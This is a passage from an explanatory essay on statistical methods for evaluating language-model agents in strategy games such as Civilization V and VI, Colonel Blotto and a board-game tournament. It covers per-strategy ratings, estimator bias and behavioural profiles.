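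A second option is to adjust for the agent's position when it makes its choice. This also needs no new games. Suppose the invented agent plays 200 games and is less consistent, sometimes pursuing science after a strong start and conquest after a weak one.

| Start | Conquest | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (80 games) | 30 wins in 60 (50%) | 10 wins in 20 (50%) |
| Weak (120 games) | 1 win in 20 (5%) | 5 wins in 100 (5%) |
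| All (200 games) | 31 wins in 80 (39%) | 15 wins in 120 (12.5%) |

Conquest still has the higher win rate in the bottom row, but the two strategies have the same win rate within each kind of start, strong or weak. To get adjusted win rates, the evaluator weights each strategy's win rate after each kind of start by that start's share of all 200 games. Both strategies then have an adjusted win rate of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

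This comparison works only if the agent sometimes makes each choice from similar positions. In the original example, it never pursued science after a strong start, so there is nothing to compare. The evaluator also needs a good measure of the position. The estimated chances of winning in the Civilization V benchmark could serve, but the model that produces them makes little use of military data, even in games that end in domination. Chen and colleagues suggest that data from a single turn don't show how a war is developing. An agent that attacks because its neighbour's army is collapsing may therefore appear to be in the same position as one that attacks a strong neighbour. The position must also be measured before the choice, because later positions are partly a result of the strategy, and adjusting for them would remove some of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

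Assigning strategies at random also accounts for circumstances the evaluator hasn't measured. If a coin toss decided the invented agent's target, conquest and science would get about the same proportion of strong starts, and each would win about 23% of its games. The evaluator should count every game under its assigned target, even if the agent disobeys, because agents may disobey most when they are losing. Random assignment requires new games, and it measures how well an agent carries out an assigned strategy, which leaves out its skill in choosing one.

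Assigning conditions without randomising gives weaker evidence about what caused a difference in results, because the conditions may differ in other ways too. One scenario in the Civilization VI benchmark allows only military victory, but it also has its own map and a higher difficulty setting. The agents won none of its four games, but these games can't be compared directly with the 19 in the standard scenario.

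Game Arena's chess tournaments are a better example. The models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers ran a second tournament in which every game began from one of 20 popular openings. Only the top two of the eleven models swapped places, and their ratings were too close to separate in either tournament. The original ranking evidently didn't depend much on the models' favourite opening.

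Replaying a saved game, which Chen and colleagues propose for future work, gives the closest comparison. The evaluator loads a position, tells the agent to aim for conquest and lets the game run to the end, then reloads the same position and repeats the run with science as the goal. If the agent keeps notes, the harness has to restore those too. Game Arena uses a similar idea to compare models at poker. Each pair of models plays every series of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, so that neither benefits from better cards.

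Because Civilization involves chance, each target needs several replays. The result holds only for the positions the evaluator selected. Chen and colleagues report model fees of 10,497 dollars for their 307 games, or about 34 dollars a game. At that rate, replaying 20 positions five times for each of four targets would take 400 games and cost about 13,700 dollars. It would cost less if the saved positions came from late in the game.

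## Rating each agent separately for each strategy

In the Civilization V benchmark, agents play ordinary games and choose their own goals. Each agent configuration has an overall rating and a separate rating for each victory type it pursued.

### The players and the schedule

Seven language models took part. Six have weights that anyone can download: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen-3.5. The seventh is Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Each model played in two configurations. In Simple, the model reads the full report on the game. In Briefed, GPT-OSS-120B first condenses the details of cities, armies and recent events into military, economic and diplomatic briefings. The playing model can specify what the briefings should focus on, but they may not recommend actions. Chen and colleagues chose a weaker model to write the briefings because they wanted to imitate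 a user with a limited budget.

The built-in AI takes two or four of the eight seats in every game. It chooses its strategy using a set of rules that volunteers have refined for more than a decade, and its rating of 1500 is the baseline. Since the same AI carries out every player's orders, a language model rated above 1500 would be making better strategic decisions than those rules produce, at least as far as the controls allow.

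The benchmark also has a floor, set by a "null" agent that picks technologies and policies at random and leaves all the strategic weights at their default values. It played four seats in 50 extra games, and its rating is 1339. By the Elo formula, the built-in AI with its strategic module should finish ahead of it about 72% of the time. Good strategy therefore adds about 161 points here, the gap between the two ratings. The 99 points that Sonnet loses with briefings are more than half of that gap.

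Budget and access to the models made the schedule uneven. The most common of the 12 line-ups of language models, with DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, played 93 of the 307 games. GLM's Simple configuration played 179 games and Sonnet's only 28. Sonnet never played against Kimi, MiniMax, Qwen or DeepSeek, so its position relative to theirs depends entirely on the opponents they shared, which were the built-in AI, GLM and GPT-OSS-120B.

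### Estimating each player's chance of winning

An average player wins one eight-player game in eight, so over Sonnet's 28 games it would win three or four. In a group of 15 games with the same strategy, it would win about two and have roughly one chance in seven of winning none, so win rates from groups this small are almost useless.

Chen and colleagues get more out of each game by estimating how close every player was to winning on every turn. They describe each player's position with 23 measures, including technologies, tourism, population, allied city-states and votes for world leader. A neural network combines these with the proportion of the game that has passed, compares the eight players, and gives each one a number u for its strength. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into chances that add up to 100%:

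chance that player i wins = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(u₈))

If one player has a strength of 1 and the other seven have 0, its chance of winning is 2.72/9.72, or 28%, and each of the others has about a 10% chance. Training adjusts the network so that it tends to give eventual winners high chances.

The training data consist of the 307 benchmark games, the 50 games with the null agent and 194 games in which the built-in AI played itself. Chen and colleagues divided these 551 games into five parts and estimated each part with a network trained on the other four, so they never used a network to estimate a game it was trained on.

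An estimator trained on the built-in AI's habits might misjudge agents that play differently, so they also tested estimators on an unfamiliar kind of player by separating games with language models from games without them. Accuracy fell only slightly.

### When a measure favours one victory type

A much simpler estimator uses only the score that Civilization V keeps for each player, which combines things such as population, cities, wonders, military strength and technology. The table below compares it with other estimators. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the estimator gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the estimator gives a randomly chosen position of an eventual winner a higher chance of winning than a randomly chosen position of a loser.

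| Estimator | Log loss | Winner's position above loser's |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% for every player | 0.377 | 50% |
| In-game score only | 0.291 | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the 23 measures) | 0.280 | 84.1% |
| The neural network used for the ratings | 0.260 | 86.5% |

Chen and colleagues separated the games by victory type and found that the score predicted domination victories well and the others poorly. Over all the games, it still achieved about three quarters of the network's improvement over giving every player a 12.5% chance of winning. Averaging had hidden the score's weakness on the other victory types, just as it hides differences between agents.

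This is probably because a conqueror gains cities and population, which raise the score, while a player can win by spaceship or by votes with a smaller empire. Civilization players had complained on forums that the winner often isn't the player with the highest score. A benchmark that ranked the losers by score would reward agents for attempting conquest, even if conquest won no more often than science.

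The 2025 experiments may show a small effect of this kind. GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.65 percentage points lower than the built-in AI's, but its score, relative to the highest in the game, was 1.3 points higher. GLM-4.6's win rate was 1.6 points lower and its score 1.8 points higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble turning good positions into victories. A score that favours conquest would produce the same pattern, since both models aimed for domination more often than the built-in AI did. All four differences are small enough to be due to chance, so we can't tell from these experiments which explanation is right.

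For the 2026 benchmark, three of the neural networks that Chen and colleagues tried had almost the same average accuracy, and the team chose the one whose accuracy varied least between victory types. This rule is sensible when the results will be split by strategy, because an estimator with a slightly better average could still be unfair to one group.

The chosen network may still be biased. The in-game score is one of its 23 inputs and has a noticeable effect on its estimates. In about a quarter of the games, the winner did not have the highest estimated standing, for example when a player won a surprise science victory. The correction described earlier moves such winners to the top but doesn't fix errors in the losers' standings. A science player that the network has underrated all game still receives a low standing, even if it was two turns from launching its spaceship when another player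 won.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the ranking depends on the choice of estimator by rating the agents with each of their seven estimators, including the one that uses only the score. The average rank correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.925, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence that the overall order is robust, but weaker evidence for the per-strategy ratings, because a bias towards conquest could raise every agent's domination rating and leave the overall order almost unchanged.

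### From estimates to ratings

A hypothetical game with three recorded turns shows how the estimates become standings. The turns come 20%, 60% and 100% of the way through, and each counts in proportion to that percentage.

| Player | Chance at 20% | Chance at 60% | Chance at 100% | Weighted average | Relative standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15% | 30% | 60% | 45% | 1.00 |
| Y | 20% | 40% | 25% | 29% | 0.65 |

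X's average is (0.2 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% + 1 × 60%)/1.8 = 45%. Y was ahead on two of the three turns, but X finishes above it because the last turn counts most. Y's relative standing is its average divided by the strongest player's, 29/45, or about 0.65. If Y had won the game despite its lower average, the correction would have put it above X.

The next step is to adjust for civilizations. Agents received civilizations at random, but over a limited number of games some got stronger ones than others. Chen and colleagues found that without this adjustment, a configuration could move two or three places in the ranking.

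Other data also show that some civilizations are much stronger than others. *650 AI Game 4UC Stats / Analysis*, a Civilization forum post by L. Vern, compares two sets of 650 eight-player games between built-in AIs. Under the standard Vox Populi rules, Austria won 31.9% of its games, compared with an average of 12.5% per civilization. With an add-on that gives each civilization more special features, Austria won 26.2%, and Siam rose from ninth place to first. Evaluators should therefore estimate each civilization's advantage under the benchmark's rules.

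The adjustment works less well for per-strategy ratings because it removes only a civilization's average advantage across all strategies, and some civilizations have abilities that suit one victory type. If an agent pursues diplomacy mainly when its civilization is good at it, part of that advantage will remain in the agent's diplomacy rating.

Chen and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry ratings to the adjusted standings, first for all games together, then separately by the target each agent held longest.

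### Level overall, far apart by strategy

Four configurations have overall ratings that don't differ measurably from the built-in AI's 1500.

| Configuration | Games | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, Briefed | 167 | 1503 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Simple | 28 | 1497 |
| Qwen-3.5, Briefed | 76 | 1496 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Briefed | 118 | 1491 |

No language model did better. Kimi, at the top of the table, is rated 12 points above MiniMax, at the bottom, which means it should finish ahead about 52% of the time. The overall ratings therefore give almost no reason to choose one over the other.

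The separate ratings vary much more widely. Kimi's Briefed configuration had a rating of 1612 in the 17 games it spent mainly pursuing domination. A player with that rating should finish ahead of a player rated 1500 in about 66% of comparisons.

Domination is Kimi's best strategy, but it barely raises Kimi's overall rating because Kimi seldom uses it. For a rough calculation, suppose that all of Kimi's opponents were rated 1500. Kimi's overall rating then means that it finished ahead of them 50.4% of the time over 167 games. If it finished ahead 65.6% of the time in the 17 domination games, it must have done so about 48.7% of the time in the other 150. That corresponds to a rating of about 1491, which is only about 12 points below its overall rating.

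The largest difference Chen and colleagues highlight is in MiniMax's Simple configuration, which has its best rating with diplomacy despite its preference for culture. It mainly pursued diplomacy in only 15 of its 118 games. Chen and colleagues give the diplomacy rating as 1713 in one place and 1659.7 in another, without explaining the discrepancy. MiniMax should finish ahead of a 1500-rated player 77% of the time at the higher rating and 71% at the lower one. Both ratings are more than 150 points above the best overall rating of any language model, so the mismatch between the strategy MiniMax prefers and the one it seems best at exists with either figure.

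Chen and colleagues see a similar mismatch in Sonnet's Simple configuration, which consistently pursues science although "its real strength may be elsewhere". The evidence for this is much weaker, because Sonnet pursued other victory types in only about three of its 28 games. Its science rating may well be unimpressive, but three games are too few to show which victory type it would be better at.

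The separate ratings also help explain the effect of briefings. Briefings raised Kimi's overall rating from 1436 to 1503 and Qwen's from 1421 to 1496. They generally improved ratings for culture, except GLM-4.7's, and had mixed effects on ratings for the other strategies. A developer who wanted to know why briefings help could therefore start by reading culture games played with and without them.

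### How much weight the separate ratings can bear

MiniMax's diplomacy rating measures the network's estimate of how promising its positions were, not how often it won. This difference matters particularly for diplomacy because the network's inputs include votes and allied city-states, which an agent pursuing diplomacy tries to collect. If the network overvalues them, the agent's rating will be too high even if it rarely wins.

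Counting wins is a simple way to check a rating. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a player rated 1713 at a table with seven players rated 1500 should win about a third of its games, or five out of 15. An average player would win about two. Fifteen games are too few for a firm conclusion, but zero wins would be a warning that the rating comes from the estimator. Evaluators who use estimated standings should publish the number of wins beside each per-strategy rating.

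Errors of this kind make comparisons between one agent's own ratings less reliable than comparisons between agents, as with the roles in Werewolf. For example, if the network overrates every agent that pursues diplomacy, MiniMax's diplomacy rating will be too high relative to its culture rating, but not relative to another agent's diplomacy rating. A claim that an agent prefers the wrong strategy depends on the less reliable kind of comparison, because it requires comparing that agent's own ratings.

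It is also hard to say what "better than the built-in AI at domination" means. The built-in AI changes its target about 20 times a game, so a game that counts as domination for it may include long periods spent on something else. If most agents that pursue domination that long tend to finish with high standings, a rating of 1612 is less remarkable than it looks next to the baseline of 1500. The average domination rating of all the agents would be a useful second reference point.

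The selection effect also applies here, because the agents chose their own targets. MiniMax may have stayed with diplomacy mainly in games where the city-states were already friendly. The sample of fifteen eight-player games is also small. It gives 105 comparisons between MiniMax and an opponent, but the seven from each game are not independent, because one lucky start improves them all. With 14 configurations and four victory types, there could be as many as 56 separate ratings, and the highest of that many uncertain ratings is probably an overestimate.

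These ratings are still useful for deciding what to test. They give good reason to suspect that MiniMax plays diplomacy well but neglects it, and an evaluator could find out by telling it to pursue diplomacy from the start. Based on Chen and colleagues' cost figures, MiniMax's Simple configuration costs about 4 dollars a game before any discounts. Sixty games with diplomacy as the assigned target, and the built-in AI in the other seven seats, would therefore cost about 250 dollars in model fees. Another 60 with culture as the target would cost the same and provide a fair comparison. For Sonnet, at about 52 dollars a game, each set of 60 would cost about 3,100 dollars.

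MiniMax would probably score below 1713 in the test, since it would have to pursue diplomacy in unsuitable games too. The recommendation to use diplomacy more often would still hold as long as MiniMax did clearly better with diplomacy than with culture.

### The procedure for another game

The same method works for any game in which the agents can pursue different strategies:

1. Include a fixed baseline player in every game, and a very weak player in some of them, so that the ratings have a zero point and a scale. Arrange the schedule so that all agents share several opponents.
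2. Save the state of the game and each agent's target on every turn, together with the final result and the type of victory. Most of this is impossible to reconstruct afterwards.
3. Decide what counts as doing well. In a two-player game, the result is enough. If the game ends with a count of points, use the finishing order. If it produces only one winner among many players, train an estimator on the saved turns and test it on games it hasn't seen.
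4. Test that measure separately for each victory type. For example, look at all games when 80% of the turns have passed, and compare the average chances that the estimator gives to the eventual winners. If future conquerors average 60% and future science winners 20%, the standings will favour conquest, and the estimator needs better inputs.
5. Label each agent's strategy in each game, and count the games in every group before computing any ratings.
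6. Fit one overall rating per agent, and then separate ratings by strategy.
7. Compare each agent's most frequent strategy with its highest-rated one. Where they differ, run new games with assigned strategies.

The count in step 5 may show that separate ratings are not worth computing. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player war game in which 15 models played 54 matches. Rushing to build and launch a nuclear weapon accounted for 85% of the wins, leaving at most about eight wins for all other strategies across all 15 models. In such a game, the evaluator would learn more by changing the rules or assigning strategies than by splitting the existing results.

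For step 6, the evaluator can treat each combination of agent and strategy as a separate competitor. "Kimi pursuing domination" and "Kimi pursuing culture" then have their own ratings, and the Elo formula becomes

P(agent i with strategy s finishes ahead of agent j with strategy t) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j,t) − R(i,s))/400))

Estimating a rating for every combination of agent and strategy at once takes the opponents' strategies into account, but it multiplies the number of ratings to estimate. With only a few games per group, keeping every opponent at its overall rating and estimating one new rating for the agent and strategy in question is more stable. Both methods take pairwise results as input, so they don't depend on how a particular game keeps score. Plomecka and colleagues reduce the results of ten very different games to this form before fitting their ratings.

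If all the opponents are copies of one baseline player, a pocket calculator will do. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which compares trained agents and language models at a card game, converts a win rate p against a fixed opponent into a rating gap:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

An agent that wins 12 of 20 conquest games against the baseline has p = 0.6 and a gap of about 70 points. If it wins 9 of 20 science games, the gap is about −35. In games with more than two players, p should be the share of opponents that the agent finishes ahead of, because an average player wins fewer than half of such games. The formula gives no finite answer when an agent has won or lost every game in a group, which happens often in small groups. In that case, the evaluator should publish the number of wins and games instead.

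## Describing how an agent plays

Sonnet 4.5's 28 games are too few to rate it separately with each strategy, but each game contains hundreds of decisions. An evaluator can turn these into a behavioural profile, a set of measurements of how an agent plays rather than how often it wins. The Civilization V benchmark's logs are detailed enough for this because they contain the game state on every turn and the model's written reason for each decision.

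### Time share and commitment

An agent's time share for a victory type is the fraction of a game it spends pursuing it, averaged over its games. An agent with no preference would spend 25% on each of the four types. Chen and colleagues found large departures from this. Sonnet 4.5's share for science was 65.0% with the full report and 77.6% with briefings, and GPT-OSS-120B with briefings spent 51.7% of its time on diplomacy. MiniMax-M2.5's two configurations spent between 36% and 42% of their time on culture and about 33% on domination.

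Agents with very different habits can divide their time in the same way. Suppose one agent switches from science to culture halfway through every game, while another pursues only science in half of its games and only culture in the rest. Both spend 50% of their time on each, although the second agent never switches during a game.

A measure of commitment can distinguish the two agents. The simplest version averages an agent's largest time share in each game over all games, which gives 50% for the agent that switches and 100% for the other. Chen and colleagues measure how concentrated an agent's time is on its favourite victory type and compare the result with the built-in AI's. Sonnet's commitment to science was 17.3 to 21.5 percentage points above that baseline. Sonnet's two time shares differ by 12.6 points but its commitment figures differ by only 4.2, so time share and commitment are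 not interchangeable here.

The built-in AI changes plans often, so almost any agent that settles on one will look committed by comparison. Strong commitment is not necessarily good. An agent may keep pursuing science because the plan is working, or because it has failed to detect that a rival is about to win.

### Pivots

Most of the language models pivot, or change targets, about two to six times per game, compared with 19.6 times for the built-in AI. Longer games allow more pivots, so the rate per 100 turns is a safer measure when game lengths differ.

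The models tend to pivot when their chance of winning is well below 12.5%. Chen and colleagues call this habit reactive, and leave open whether it reflects a lack of initiative or a willingness to persist with a plan. However, using 12.5% as the threshold can exaggerate the pattern. If the leader of an eight-player game has a 44% chance of winning and the other seven players have 8% each, most pivots would fall below the threshold even if everyone changed targets at random moments. A fairer test would compare an agent's average chance of winning when it pivots with its average over all turns.

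The direction of pivots may identify a model better than their number. With four targets, there are twelve possible changes, such as from science to culture. Chen and colleagues calculated how many times per game each configuration made each change, then correlated these lists of rates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.76 between the two configurations of the same model and only 0.07 between configurations of different models. A model therefore tended to make similar changes whether it read the full report or the briefings.

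This is good evidence that a habit persists across the two setups, but it has limits. Both configurations of a model always played in the same games, so having the same rivals could explain some of the similarity. Different models often shared games too, so an evaluator could check this by correlating only the pairs that did. The pattern of pivots also overlaps with time share, because an agent that nearly always returns to science will have many pivots towards science. And correlation ignores the overall rate, so an agent that makes every kind of change twice as often as another correlates perfectly with it.

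### Monitoring and follow-through in Civilization VI

The Civilization VI benchmark shows that a profile can add information when there are too few wins to compare. Andrews and colleagues ran 23 complete games, each with one language model playing against the game's built-in opponents.

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats without a check on victory progress in the last 20 turns | Plans carried out within ten turns |
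|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Not reported |

A statistical test of the wins and losses gave p = 0.530, which means that if the four models were equally good, luck alone would produce results at least this uneven about half the time. The agents' final scores, measured as a share of the winner's score, also showed no clear difference between the models.

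Some behaviour differed more clearly between models. Andrews and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in 13 measures was between models rather than between games played by the same model. The figure was about 0.72 for the share of the land an agent had explored by turn 100, but close to zero or negative for the number of cities and most final totals. The highest figure may be partly luck, because the analysis compared 13 measures across only 19 games, and Andrews and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

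Their two main measures come from the record of tool calls and from a diary that the agents had to keep. The proactive monitoring rate is

monitoring rate = calls that check the wider strategic situation / all calls except routine ones such as ending a turn

Checks on diplomacy and on progress towards victory count as monitoring. The monitoring rate ranged from 0.96% to 2.13% across the models. Every agent received the same written playbook, which recommended checking victory progress every 20 turns, but the agents checked it only every 30 to 75 turns.

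In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's approaching victory at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent never checked during the last 20 turns. The low rate of checking would by itself produce roughly this many misses. An agent that checks every 40 turns, for example, will miss half of all 20-turn periods. The agents also did not check more often as the end approached.

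Comparing agents by their monitoring rates can mislead because the total number of calls depends on how they play. Suppose two agents each check victory progress eight times, but one makes 2,000 calls and the other makes 4,000 because it has a larger army to move. Their rates for this check are 0.4% and 0.2%. Dividing by the number of opportunities is often better. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test of language models at the board game Ludo, uses such measures. When Claude 3.5 Haiku rolled a six, which allows a player to bring out a new piece, it moved an existing piece instead 95% of the time. In Civilization VI, an evaluator could count the 20-turn periods in which an agent made at least one check.

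Andrews and colleagues stress that a higher monitoring rate is not necessarily better, and that they have not shown more checks would win more games. An agent that learns of a rival's spaceship 20 turns before launch may still be unable to stop it. The study also had no random or scripted player using the same tools, so there is no baseline for judging whether 2% is low. The comparison with the playbook's 20 turns is firmer, but it measures how well agents follow advice as well as how they choose to play.

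The other measure, follow-through, is the share of plans in an agent's diary that the agent carries out within ten turns, with half credit for partial success. It ranged from 48.2% to 65.8%. Some plans took longer, but 27.5% were still undone after 20 turns.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest follow-through but two of the three wins, so higher follow-through did not go with winning in this small sample. An agent can lose credit for sensibly changing its plans, or score well by planning only easy things. The measure covers plans that the playbook required the agents to write down, and the diary entries were not a random sample. The three models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so their order could change with more data.

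### People and models against the same opponents

A profile can also consist of results against different kinds of opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models at rock-paper-scissors. The data on people came from an earlier experiment, in which 411 participants made about 129,000 choices. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and countered them. Wang and colleagues had four models play 20 games against every bot under matching conditions.

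People and models both won less often against more complex bots, and none of them could exploit the most complex of the fixed-rule bots. But against the next two most complex ones, people and GPT-OSS-120B did no better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 did much better.

Players also differ in how their results change over time. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 found the bots' patterns sooner than people did, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT-OSS-120B won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it struggled with the growing record of past moves. An average over all 300 rounds would combine how fast a player learns with how well that player does by the end.

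To explain these results, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. It searched for short programs that predict a player's next move. The programs for people and GPT-OSS-120B track how often the opponent plays each of the three moves. The programs for the Gemini models also use the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table.

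The order of moves matters against a bot that keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors. The bot plays each move a third of the time, so a player who only counts moves finds nothing to exploit, but one who remembers what followed each move can predict the next one every time.

The programs for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other models' choices about as well as those of their own model, while the program for people predicted the models' choices less well. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as descriptions of what happens inside a model. The program for people describes the average person, and an expert might play quite differently.

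### Types of strategy in Colonel Blotto

In a game with a single decision, a profile can be a distribution of strategies. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) held tournaments in a version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing resources. Each player divides up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. The player who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the player with more states wins the match. Every strategy plays every other strategy once.

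One tournament had 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 language models. Dagaev and colleagues sorted the strategies by how many "strong" states each had. A state was strong if it got more than 11 trips, because an equal split gives each state about 11.

| Strong states | People's strategies | Models' strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 48.3% | 18.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
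| 1 | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| None | 2.0% | 27.5% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The published categories run from one to eight strong states and leave out 27.5% of the models' strategies. Those strategies must have had no strong states, because nine would need at least 108 trips and only 100 are available. For example, a strategy that makes 11 trips to every state uses 99 trips and has no strong states.

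Nearly half of the people chose five strong states, the fewest needed for a majority. Most of the best strategies also included a few trips to the weaker states, which is enough to win any that an opponent abandons. People won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models, and took all of the top ten places.

Strategies in the same category can differ widely. The category for strategies with one strong state includes both 12 trips to one state with 11 to each of the others, and 92 trips to one state with one to each of the others. People in this category won 3.29 states per match, compared with 4.14 for the models, which suggests that the two groups used different strategies.

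The models' average scores also varied widely, from 67 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 294 for Gemini 2.5 Pro out of a possible 413, so the combined distribution may not describe any individual model well. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that they might have played differently with other prompts or a chance to learn from earlier matches. The result doesn't contradict the models' success at rock-paper-scissors, where they could study an opponent for 300 rounds.

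### Profiles that include the result

When a game produces many measurements, an evaluator can use clustering to group similar games and see how an agent's games are distributed among the groups. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this for a strategy game in which each player mines resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. Eighteen models played 900 games, producing 1,800 records, one per player per game. The clustering algorithm sorted the records into ten groups.

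The two highest-rated models spread their games across the groups very differently. GPT-6 Astra played 93 of its 100 games the same way, with an early attack built around the marauder, an infantry unit. Claude Fable 5.1 had no more than 26 games in any group.

Astra won all 93 of those games, but that record overstates the attack's success because the groups depend on measurements from the whole game, including whether the army survived. Astra's four defeats began with a similar opening and ended up in other groups because the attack failed. With those games included, the opening won about 96% of the time. Artiles and colleagues warn that their groups describe how a game unfolded, not a strategy chosen in advance. To describe strategies, an evaluator should group games using only measurements from the early game.

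### Does the profile belong to the model or its setup?

Artiles and colleagues also showed how much a model's profile can change with its prompt and its opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 92 of its 100 tournament games in a style marked by failed orders and a late army. The researchers then had another model study Haiku's practice games against simple bots and write a short handbook of advice. Haiku had lost all ten games against Claude Sonnet 5 without the handbook. With the handbook in its prompt, it won 55% of its games against Sonnet, and those games resembled Astra's marauder attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 it still never won, and its games resembled those of players whose armies were shrinking.

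In the Civilization V benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 spent 46.7% of its time on diplomacy when it received briefings, up from 27.4% without them. This shift is harder to explain. One of the briefings was about diplomacy, so it may have drawn the model's attention to it. But Sonnet 4.5 received the same kind of briefings and moved further towards science, so the format alone can't explain the shift. The briefings also left out some details about spies and other players' opinions, and came with a tool for directing their focus. Separate tests would be needed to find out which change mattered.

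An evaluator needs to know how much a profile varies under the same setup before attributing a difference to a change in setup. Suppose that, in repeated batches of games with one prompt, an invented model J's science share ranges from 57% to 63% and model K's from 17% to 23%. With a reworded prompt, J's share falls to 45% and K's to 12%. Both are below the earlier ranges, so the wording clearly affected both models. The exact shares therefore apply only to the prompt used, but J favoured science much more than K did under both prompts.

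*Read and Ignore* (2026), which examines agents in public service scenarios, found a similar mixture. It tested two models with four rewordings of the prompt in four scenarios, running each combination ten times. Each model kept the same general type of outcome throughout, but particular rates varied widely. In an education scenario, the model Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another.

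Changing the story around a decision is a stronger test. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) uses investigation games with the same stages, number of locations and types of action, but different plots, such as a disease outbreak on an island and a diamond theft in a mansion. In Civilization, an evaluator could give the victory types neutral names. If Sonnet then stopped favouring science, its preference probably depended more on the word "science" than on the rules.

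Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for habits that belong to models across many setups. They analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working in 50 harnesses on tasks such as programming and research. After subtracting the average effect of each task and harness, they put 318 measures through three tests:

1. **Stability:** divide a model's runs on one kind of task into two random halves, and check that differences between models and tasks look much the same in both.
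2. **Consistency:** check that models which score high on one kind of task also tend to score high on others.
3. **Separation:** check that at least 10% of the remaining variation lies between models rather than between runs of the same model.

Of the 318 measures, 179 passed the stability test, 118 of those were also consistent, and 79 passed all three tests. Models seem to have lasting habits, such as how often they state a plan, but about three quarters of the measures failed at least one test. The separation test is also easy to pass, since a measure can pass even if 90% of its variation is between runs of one model. A single game may therefore show little about a model's usual behaviour.

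The same tests would work for time shares and pivots, given enough games in several setups. But when a harness affects models differently, as the briefings did with DeepSeek and Sonnet, subtracting its average effect would leave much of each model's shift in its profile.

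## Comparing results across games with different demands

A leaderboard that covers several games averages over games, just as an overall win rate averages over strategies. If all agents play the same games equally often, a reversal like the one between C and D can't happen. But strengths in different games can still cancel out, as they did for A and B.

### Equal averages in ten board games

In Zhang and colleagues' board-game tournament, each configuration played every game four times from each of the three seats. The researchers also rated each game's rules from 0 to 2 on six features. The table shows two of these features, followed by the placement scores of four configurations. A game gets a 2 for spatial planning if adjacency, connections or packing are central to it, and a 2 for hidden information if private hands or goals are central. Terra and Sol are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6,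 and Codex, OpenCode and Qwen Code are harnesses.

| Game | Spatial planning | Hidden information | Terra, Codex | Sol, Codex | Sol, OpenCode | Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0 | 0 | 70.8% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Brass | 2 | 2 | 79.2% | 95.8% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Ark Nova | 2 | 2 | 75.0% | 95.8% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
| Azul | 2 | 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
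| Harmonies | 2 | 0 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Carcassonne | 2 | 0 | 39.6% | 66.7% | 81.2% | 91.7% |
| Castles of Burgundy | 2 | 0 | 41.7% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| 7 Wonders | 0 | 2 | 41.7% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 41.7% |
| Splendor | 0 | 1 | 37.5% | 66.7% | 54.2% | 70.8% |
| Wingspan | 0 | 2 | 45.8% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| **Average** | | | 50.2% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 70.2% |

Terra's overall average is a middling 50.2%, but it averages 75.0% in Century, Brass and Ark Nova and 36.8% in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne. Anyone who chose an agent for Brass by overall average would pass over Terra, even though it came second in that game.

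Sol has almost the same average in both harnesses, but its best games differ. With Codex it does best in Brass and Ark Nova, and with OpenCode in Century and Castles of Burgundy. The evidence for this difference is weaker because each score comes from only twelve matches.

A conventional search program is a more extreme case. In a separate set of 60 matches against language models, it averaged 44.6%, close to DeepSeek V4 Flash's 42.9% in the main tournament. DeepSeek scored between 29% and 54% in every game, while the search program scored 83% in Brass but came last in all six of its Wingspan matches.

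### Grouping the games

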